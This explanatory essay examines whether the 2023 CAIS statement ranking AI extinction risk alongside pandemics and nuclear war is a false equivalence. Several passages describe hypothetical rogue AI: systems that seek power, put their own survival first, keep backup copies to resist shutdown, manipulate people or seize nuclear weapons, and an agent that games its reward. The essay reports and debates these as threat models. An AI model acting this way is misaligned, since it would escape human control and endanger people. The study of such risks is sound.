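# Is it a false equivalence to rank AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war?

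## What did the 2023 statement say, and did it equate the three risks?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause the death of every human. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Many people who worry about extinction have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and that its makers might fail to control. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about this risk with several hundred signatures. In the CAIS statement, the signatories placed AI extinction next to pandemics and nuclear war.

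Critics objected almost immediately that the comparison gave a conjecture the credibility of two established dangers. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed many people, in ways that doctors and physicists can explain, while AI has never wiped out a population. A false equivalence treats two things as alike in a respect in which they differ, so whether the signatories committed one depends on in what respect, if any, they treated the three risks as alike.

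### The sentence and its purpose

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of a preamble, a list of names and one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The preamble is more than twice as long as the sentence, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In it, CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that a worried researcher would know that others were worried too.

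David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed the one-sentence form because he thought it could win broader agreement than a longer letter. He later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that human extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it".

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave a similar account in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), by the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. The text was short so that experts who disagreed about the specific dangers or remedies could still sign it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause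 in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few came from the leading AI companies. The CAIS statement made no such demand, and the heads of three of those companies signed it.

The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists academic AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, executives from Microsoft and Google, philosophers, economists, legal scholars, a former president of Estonia, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta had signed.

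The statement was so brief that people could sign it while disagreeing about the dangers and the remedies. Their signatures therefore show little about what each of them believed, and much of the later argument over the comparison arose from that uncertainty.

### Three things "equivalent" could mean

The statement uses the word "extinction" once, for AI. It lists pandemics and nuclear war as examples of "societal-scale risks", a phrase that could cover anything from a decade of hardship to human extinction. The word "other" places AI extinction in that class too. The statement gives no probabilities or dates and does not rank the three risks.

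A reader who thinks the signatories declared the three risks equivalent could mean any of the following:

- Equal probability. Example: "AI is as likely to wipe us out this century as a nuclear war is to break out."
- Equal severity. Example: "An AI disaster would kill as many people as a nuclear war would."
- A place on the same list of priorities. Example: "Governments that pay for pandemic preparedness and arms control should pay for work on AI extinction as well."

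Nothing in the 22-word statement implies that the three risks are equally likely. There is little support for equal severity either. If anything, the wording suggests that AI is the worse risk, since the signatories wrote of "extinction" from AI but used the milder "societal-scale risks" for pandemics and nuclear war. They plainly did assert that AI extinction risk belongs on the list of global priorities, but "alongside" does not have to mean equal priority. Most governments treat both cancer research and road safety as priorities, and nobody infers from this that the two get, or deserve, the same budget.

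However, whether a danger belongs on a short list of global priorities depends partly on how likely it is. One common way to compare dangers is to multiply the chance of each by the number of deaths it would cause. To use invented numbers, a danger with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 80 million people has an expected toll of 8 million, and so does a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. A planner who goes by expected deaths would rank the two equally, although their probabilities and death tolls each differ by a factor of 100. But if the chance of the second danger were 1 in a billion, its expected toll would be 8 people, and it would not belong on the list. So anyone who signs the statement for this kind of reason must think the probability of AI extinction is more than negligible. The statement contains no argument for that. A critic who says that the probability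 is negligible, or that nobody can know it, is disagreeing with the statement rather than merely misreading it.

### Where "on a par" came from

Many people nonetheless took the statement to mean that the risks were equal, and the Center for AI Safety had encouraged that reading. It titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". "On scale with" compares the size of the risks, which the statement itself does not do, and the headline leaves out pandemics. In the body of the release, Hendrycks said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that the "same level of effort" was needed for future AI. He also compared the moment with the one atomic scientists faced before the bomb. Calling for equal effort is still a claim about priorities, but a much stronger one than listing the risks together.

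Journalists followed the headline in treating the risks as equal. Roose opened the New York Times report by writing that the signatories thought AI should count as a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The Spokesman-Review ran the Washington Post's story as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). In a report that BusinessLIVE published as *AI threat on par with 'pandemics and nuclear war', industry executives warn* (2023), Reuters wrote that the executives had urged policymakers to "equate" the risks. Fortune (2023) wrote of "threats to humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". This wording makes the risks equal and also presents pandemics and nuclear war as threats to the survival of the species, which the signatories had not called them.

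Politicians used the same version. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told reporters that people would be concerned by reports that AI poses "existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars". Sunak was describing the coverage and trying to reassure the public, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase as a considered ranking, but it does show how much the wording had changed within days.

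People were also comparing AI to nuclear technology before CAIS published its statement on 30 May. The week before, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices the use of nuclear technology. That same week, Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, told the Washington Post, in remarks reprinted by the Spokesman-Review, that the harms of AI were real but not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". He was not responding to the statement, which had not yet come out, but its readers were already primed to take it as likening AI to nuclear weapons.

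The stronger reading then drew criticism. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay on the website of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, quotes the CAIS statement and then criticises the comparison of AI to the abrupt devastation of a nuclear strike as a "misleadingly simple analogy". This is a fair criticism of the headlines, and perhaps of the press release, but the statement's 22 words don't mention suddenness or immediate effects.

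### What signatories thought they had signed

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and was surprised by the coverage. Two days after publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought that AI posed "a similar risk to pandemics and nuclear war", one worth taking seriously without panic, and he had read the statement that way. He had reasoned that the world could surely put as much work into AI risk as it puts into preparing for pandemics, which he considered a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparison, and he resolved to stop signing group statements.

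This is close to the reverse of the usual complaint. Schneier was happy with the equivalence and objected to the extinction.

Krueger, by contrast, proposed the sentence and would probably rank AI higher than it does. In the Canadian testimony, he said that superintelligent AI was about five years off if nobody acted, and that preventing it should be "the number one foreign policy priority of every nation". For him, the word "alongside" is if anything too weak. He and Schneier both signed the 22-word statement, but neither believes that the three risks are equal in every respect.

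### What the public made of it

Within days of the statement's release, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about it. The results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and has long taken the risk of extinction from AI seriously. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 US adults through Prolific, an online panel, and kept the 2,407 who consented and passed its attention checks. Because people choose to join such panels, the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and adjusted the totals to match the adult population. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. On a question about support rather than agreement, they estimated that 58% were in favour and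 22% against.

Agreeing with the statement does not seem to have required much worry about AI. An estimated 68% of the public worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Half would put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. Rethink Priorities warned that a person could agree with the statement and still oppose policies that made AI a priority comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Someone could also support particular measures on AI but reject the comparison.

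The follow-up survey is more useful for the question of equivalence. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why. Researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, and one answer could count under several headings. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet.

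Many in the largest group objected to the comparison itself. One found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and a third was "Not sure the risks are all equivalent". Others complained that CAIS had left out climate change. Younger people were much more likely than older people to say that something else should come first (43.3% versus 27.8%).

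About 123 people (36% of 342) raised the objection, or roughly one in nine of everyone in the follow-up. Some of them had only climate change in mind and did not reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. A few others raised the objection in answers that the researchers put in other categories. One in nine is a rough guide at best, because Rethink Priorities did not adjust this sample to match the population. People may also have thought of their stated reasons only after forming their view.

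The think tank makes a distinction similar to the one above in its own discussion. Some people may take "alongside" to mean that AI is just as important as the other risks, some that it belongs in roughly the same class, and some only that it should be part of a broader portfolio. Survey respondents were not asked which meaning they had in mind. The survey also did not test the sentence without the comparison, which would have shown whether mentioning pandemics and nuclear war increased support for the statement overall.

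### Signatories from the other two fields

Some of the people who signed the statement work on nuclear war or pandemics, and they would probably have been among the first to notice if the comparison insulted the seriousness of those dangers. They include Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who studies nuclear winter; Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks.

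The fuller list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* adds Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, and Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also includes Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and Leonid Chindelevitch, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked on pandemic preparedness at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, signed too, but so did that organisation's co-chief executive and its programme officer for AI governance. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of what pandemic specialists outside the AI field think.

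Kane and Weber, who had held high office in disarmament and weapons defence, signed a statement that listed AI extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their support is evidence against one version of the complaint, that AI people used the comparison to make AI risk sound serious without understanding pandemics or nuclear war.

The nuclear and pandemic specialists who signed were mostly trusting other people's judgment on the probability of AI extinction, since knowing how an arms treaty works or how a virus spreads does not make anyone an authority on whether a future AI could kill everyone. Schneier's case shows that a signature does not prove the signer believed in the extinction risk or thought the three risks were equal. The signatories were also self-selected. CAIS verified their identities by email or personal contact, but it published no count of the nuclear and pandemic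 specialists who read the statement and declined to sign.

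## Does AI extinction lack the known mechanism and history that the other two have?

Some of the Americans who rejected the CAIS statement simply felt that AI was not as bad as nuclear war. Academic critics had a more definite complaint. They wanted a mechanism, meaning a described chain of causes leading from a hazard to the harm, and a precedent, a past event of the same kind from which to estimate frequency or severity. None of them set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

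1. Pandemics and nuclear war have known mechanisms and precedents.
2. Extinction from AI has neither.
3. A danger that has neither does not belong on the same list of global priorities as dangers that have both.
4. So the signatories were wrong to list AI extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Has anyone explained how it would happen?

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was the bluntest, writing that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". His comment appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments that the British press office gathered for journalists. A lack of evidence counts against a threat only if the evidence should have appeared by now. If the danger comes from AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2023, the AI of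 2023 might have shown little sign of it.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, asked only for a scenario. He complained in the same set of comments that the statement gave "not a single indication" of which one could kill 8 billion people. He ruled out unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination, and thought "the burden should be on those who have written this statement".

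Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and teaches at Stanford, wrote of AI in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a June letter to his newsletter's readers, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He respected several of the signatories, promised to keep an open mind, and began talking to people who disagreed with him. In late 2023, he said in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, that he still saw no "plausible path" to extinction and that most arguments for one boiled down to "it could happen".

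Cristianini was right about the 22-word statement, which contains no scenario. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories, had published an account of the mechanism, *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), on 22 May, eight days before the statement. DW noted that CAIS had also posted a discussion of Bengio's ideas before the statement. Three weeks after the statement, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* (2023) announced a longer paper on the subject.

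Bengio builds the case in steps:

- Human brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
- A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
- Engineers already train AI systems to pursue goals by rewarding them for success. Someone who combined that method with superintelligence could build an AI that pursued goals in the world without supervision.
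- Unless those goals reliably included human well-being, such an AI could do catastrophic harm when people competed with it for resources or got in its way.
- Nobody yet knows how to guarantee safe goals, so once the recipe for superintelligence is known, someone could build a dangerous version.

He then describes three ways that could happen. In the simplest, someone who wants to kill a great many people builds the AI for that purpose. He contrasts AI with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region at a time. An AI could also do harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle. Finally, competition between companies and between armies could favour ever more autonomous systems, until one of these systems put its own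 survival first.

This is a mechanism, but a sketchy one. Most of the steps concern what someone could build, and Bengio concedes that "could" does not mean "will". He also defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could be catastrophic for "a large fraction of humans" and perhaps for the species. The argument therefore supports a risk of catastrophe, but extinction would also require an AI able and disposed to kill the survivors. Bengio admitted to a "lack of clarity" about how such catastrophes could happen.

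Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the step about goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as saying that she does not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Bengio had answered this point in *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (24 June 2023), arguing that an AI may understand perfectly well what people want without wanting to do it. That seems logically right, since con artists can understand what their victims want without wanting to help them. But it shows only that such an AI is possible, and Mitchell's claim was about what a superintelligent system would actually be like.

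### Multiplying the steps

Both Bengio and Ng tried to put the mechanism into numbers. In the FAQ, Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and regulation do not change much:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
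- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. To use invented numbers, suppose that A, B and C each have a probability of 50% and that defences (D) have a 90% chance of working. The risk is 3.75%, or about 1 in 27. If defences instead have a 99.99% chance of working, it falls to about 1 in 27,000. So two people who agree on A, B and C could still give estimates of the risk that differ a thousandfold, because they disagree about defences.

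Ng gave the Senate forum his own estimate for the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone also at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million, which for 8 billion people is an expected toll of 800 deaths per century. A danger with that expected toll would not belong on a list of global priorities.

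Ng said that the calculation was only an illustration of the method, and its inputs are easy to question. If leading AI systems share training methods, whatever makes one of them go wrong may also affect the others, which would then be less able to restrain it. Bengio also worried that a sudden technical jump would leave one system far ahead of everything that might restrain it. But nobody had measured Bengio's four probabilities either.

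Ng gives the example of a rogue AI that is asked to cut carbon emissions and decides that the best way is to wipe out humans, which is nearly the same as Bengio's climate example. Ng had said that he could see no plausible path to extinction, but he then described a possible path and argued that it was extremely unlikely. That position is reasonable, but it is different from objecting that there is no mechanism at all.

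People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, suggested to the Science Media Centre that people imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access. If nobody can prove that the aliens could not find a way to eliminate humans, he thought, it is prudent to treat them as a threat. Ng also used aliens, but to argue the opposite. He said he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out. Ng's argument is stronger, because almost nothing can be proved impossible and Thomas's rule would therefore count far too many things as threats. Bengio's case doesn't need the rule, because he gives positive reasons for each step.

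### No history to go on

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis made the objection from precedent in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House in June 2023. They wrote that nuclear weapons had posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how destructive the weapons were. For AI, they found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk. They wanted people to examine the possibility step by step as evidence came in, rather than ignore it.

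The risk of nuclear war can fairly be called "known", but "quantifiable" is an overstatement. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a small nuclear weapon does to a city. They provide very little evidence of how often nuclear wars happen, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons and only one side had them. Any estimate of the probability of a nuclear war between great powers therefore relies heavily on judgment. The bombings also don't show whether such a war could kill everyone.

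Estimates of AI extinction risk rest on even less evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of this kind of risk: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

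*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, examines how extinctions have happened. Blake Richards wrote it with three co-authors, and three of the four belong to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. They argue that one species wipes out another in one of three ways: it competes for resources, it hunts or over-consumes the other species, or it alters the climate or habitat. "None of these three cases apply to AI as it stands," they write. AI cannot hunt people, and it depends on them for power, chips and repairs. To do without humans, an AI would first need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene along the way. They say that extinction by a rogue AI is "not an impossibility", but deny that it should be a global priority on a par with nuclear war and pandemic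 prevention.

Bengio sees a loose precedent for AI extinction. In the FAQ he points out that smarter species have driven less smart ones to extinction, often without meaning to, and mentions other hominids and the more than 900 species lost in the past 500 years. Richards and his co-authors reply that intelligence does not decide these cases. They cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good counterexample to the claim that smarter species always win, but it is awkward for an essay meant to reassure. The plants had no hostile intent and were doing something no organism had done on that scale before, so anyone reasoning from earlier extinctions would have missed the danger.

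Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would be much use once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and keep backup copies of itself in case anyone tried to switch it off. They think the checkpoint before anyone builds one is more promising, but it works only if developers recognise the danger and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, where co-author Risto Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. The point about the pause is stronger than their account of what a superintelligence could do, which rests mostly on defining it as far better than humans at practically everything. Richards and his colleagues could fairly ask how anyone knows that such a thing will exist.

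David Krueger, who proposed the statement's one-sentence form, has also replied to the demand for a track record. Casper and colleagues, including Krueger, point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. They fear that a narrow focus on past evidence would lead AI to its own "Chernobyl moment". They also argue that waiting for evidence before regulating can make evidence harder to get, since AI companies choose what they disclose. The Challenger example shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. But the shuttle engineers had specific warnings about a machine they understood, so the example supports acting without a precedent far more than it supports acting without a well-understood mechanism.

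The least discussed premise is that a danger needs a known mechanism and a precedent to be ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and his co-authors give a reason to doubt it. They note that a large asteroid strike is a known existential risk and has happened before, yet the world spends little on preventing one because the probability is low, and they approve. By their own reasoning, probability should determine a danger's priority. Precedents and mechanisms help us estimate that probability. When a danger has neither, its probability is hard to estimate but not necessarily small. Bengio describes this as the difference between "unlikely" and "uncertain".

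### The bomb before 1945, and the pandemic before 2020

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave two historical replies to this objection in the center's press release on the day the statement came out. He said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". He also said, "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19."

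The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the first reply. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were conceivable. An adviser who insisted on precedent would have dismissed the warning, because physicists in Chicago didn't achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until more than three years later, and the United States didn't explode the first atomic bomb until July 1945.

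But by the summer of 1939 the physicists had measured roughly how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. They had also found that it throws out more than one neutron on average, enough in principle to split further nuclei and keep the reaction going. They knew what they still had to find out to tell whether anyone could make a usable bomb from this.

The counterpart for AI would be a measured tendency in existing systems to act against their makers' intentions, and a tested theory of how that tendency grows with capability and what harm would follow. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) stressed the speed of progress since 2019, when the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. That comparison measures capability and doesn't directly show whether AI systems act against their makers' intentions or what harm would follow.

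Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) comes closer. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. OpenAI once rewarded an AI agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly. The atomic comparison requires this sort of relationship, though this example came from a single study.

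The evidence for the rest of the chain was much weaker. In October 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in pursuit of goals its makers had not intended, and judged the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. Most regarded the evidence for this kind of power-seeking as at least somewhat speculative, and several said experimental results were only a small part of why they worried.

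On that evidence, AI researchers in 2023 were far from the position of physicists in 1939. The 1910s might be a closer match, and Bengio mentions in the FAQ that people were already proposing controls on atomic power then. Physicists knew from radioactivity that atoms held enormous energy, but they did not know how to release it at will. A warning then would have been correct, but it would have come about 30 years early and been impossible to confirm at the time.

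The Manhattan Project also produced a closer parallel to AI extinction than the bomb itself. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Bengio cites this episode to show that people will take extraordinary risks, since the first test went ahead anyway. It is just as relevant to precedent, because serious scientists investigated the scenario even though it had no history. That supports Hendrycks's view that an unprecedented danger deserves attention. The physicists then calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire could not spread. Nobody can do a calculation like that for superintelligence, which supports the critics' view that the physicists were much better placed to assess their risk.

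Hendrycks's comparison with COVID-19 is weaker. Most of the public may have given little thought to pandemics before 2020, but specialists were thinking about them. They had the record of the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, and of smaller influenza pandemics in 1957, 1968 and 2009. They understood how respiratory viruses spread, and governments had already drawn up plans. COVID-19 therefore shows that the public and politicians can neglect a danger even when it has a well-understood mechanism and several precedents. This answers anyone who says that AI cannot be serious because ordinary people aren't worried about it, but not Afina and Lewis, whose complaint was about the evidence available to experts. Epidemiologists also broadly agreed that another pandemic would come, whereas AI researchers were publicly split. Ng and Hinton discussed this split after Ng's letter,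 and Analytics India Magazine reports that both thought AI researchers needed to reach a consensus like the one climate scientists have.

### Critics of the analogy who accept the danger

Much of the criticism cited against the statement is about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. Two very different technologies can both be dangerous, so these critics should be distinguished from those who think the risk is negligible.

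In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, published by Vox in July 2023, Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda argue that AI and nuclear weapons "remain fundamentally distinct". Nuclear weapons exist only to destroy or to threaten destruction, and only states have them, whereas AI covers everything from social media to medical diagnosis and almost anyone can use it. They object to bad regulation and bad journalism, and to prominent people who "vaguely liken" AI to nuclear weapons, or misaligned AI to pandemics. But they allow that these people's concerns may be accurate in the medium to long term, and one of the two writers got ChatGPT to explain how to make a dirty bomb.

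Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whose Stanford essay against likening AI to a nuclear strike first appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), accept that AI demands urgent policy. According to Stanford FSI, they argue that AI is more like nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, because it is a disruption that spreads through many systems in uncertain ways. But nuclear winter is the part of nuclear war with the least history behind it, since nobody has ever observed one and what scientists know about it comes largely from computer models.

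Similarly, Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. One difference they list is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", but they also list catastrophic risk as a similarity. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky prefers a different comparison, which would move AI closer to pandemics, the other danger in the CAIS statement.

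Heidy Khlaaf does not fit neatly with either group, because she raises the mechanism objection but still wants AI companies to be closely regulated. In Khlaaf (2023), *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for TIME, she writes that scientists had studied nuclear catastrophe meticulously even during the Manhattan Project, whereas there was "no scientific basis or evidence for how or when AGI will emerge". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can. Nuclear regulators check every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. If AI companies want to invoke nuclear war, she argues, they should "take the analogy to completion" and accept that level of scrutiny for the systems they already sell. This charge of inconsistency would hold even if the extinction risk were real.

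The RealClearWorld opinion article *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) still makes the full objection. It calls nuclear weapons "genuinely apocalyptic" and AI "far more manageable" because AI has no agency and does not spontaneously develop goals. Even if that were true, it would not rule out Bengio's simplest scenario, in which a murderous human supplies the goal. The article itself counts human misuse among the real risks.

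Some organisations that work on nuclear weapons have moved closer to the signatories' view. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, described AI and nuclear war as "two existential challenges" that governments could no longer handle separately. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* lists AI among "apocalyptic dangers" with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, though AI is the only one of the four it calls a "potential threat".

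## Are pandemics and nuclear war themselves proven extinction risks?

Pandemics and nuclear war have caused mass death, but the CAIS statement was about extinction from AI, so a fair comparison would look at the evidence that pandemics and nuclear war could cause extinction. There is no precedent for that either, because humanity has survived every pandemic and the one war in which nuclear weapons were used.

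### How far the record goes

According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, credible estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 cluster around two figures, 110,000 and 210,000. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people, about 3% of everyone then alive. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years, or roughly one person in 500.

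To leave nobody alive, a disease would have to kill a share of humanity more than 30 times larger than the 1918 influenza did. But our survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because no species can have its own extinction on record. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

### What the models of nuclear war leave alive

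Nuclear war threatens people far from the explosions mainly through the crop failures of a nuclear winter, which scientists can study only in models.

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led a study of the resulting famine, which Nature Food published in August 2022. Alan Robock, one of the nuclear specialists who later signed the CAIS statement, was a co-author. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported that in the worst case, 5 billion people would be "on the brink of death".

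Xia's team fed six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into models of climate, crops and fisheries. The smallest amount corresponds to a week-long war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That war kills 27 million people directly and leaves 255 million without food by the end of the second year. If the two countries use 500 larger weapons, the war kills 164 million directly and leaves 2.5 billion without food. The largest war, with 4,400 weapons, involves the United States, Russia and several other countries. It kills 360 million people directly, cuts the calories from crops by about 90% within three or four years, and leaves 5.3 billion without food.

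The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, so even the largest war it models would leave about 1 billion alive after two years. Australia does relatively well because its people eat mostly wheat, and wheat harvests there don't fall much in the model. But according to the study, many refugees would probably arrive.

The real outcome could be worse. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food would stop, but also that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which seems optimistic for governments that have just fought a nuclear war. The study also left out radioactive contamination and wrecked infrastructure. But the soot modelling is uncertain too. The best real-world check comes from the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere and circled the world as the models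 predict. Those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the study would produce.

Some people who worry a great deal about AI are not very worried about nuclear winter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI-driven progress might bring, considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even if countries fired all their current weapons, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 5 billion deaths, so even the catastrophic effects of nuclear war remain unsettled. Neither work predicts extinction from today's arsenals.

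### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy in the cold war, assessed AI for the US government as one of six global hazards, along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and impacts from space (RAND, 2024). In May 2025, RAND's Michael Vermeer and two colleagues published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

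Vermeer began the study as a sceptic. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three tools an AI might use.

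**Nuclear weapons.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the RAND report's three routes to nuclear use. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or faked technical data, or an AI might seize control of the weapons through computer networks. None of these led to extinction. According to Vermeer, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Some people would survive and could rebuild.

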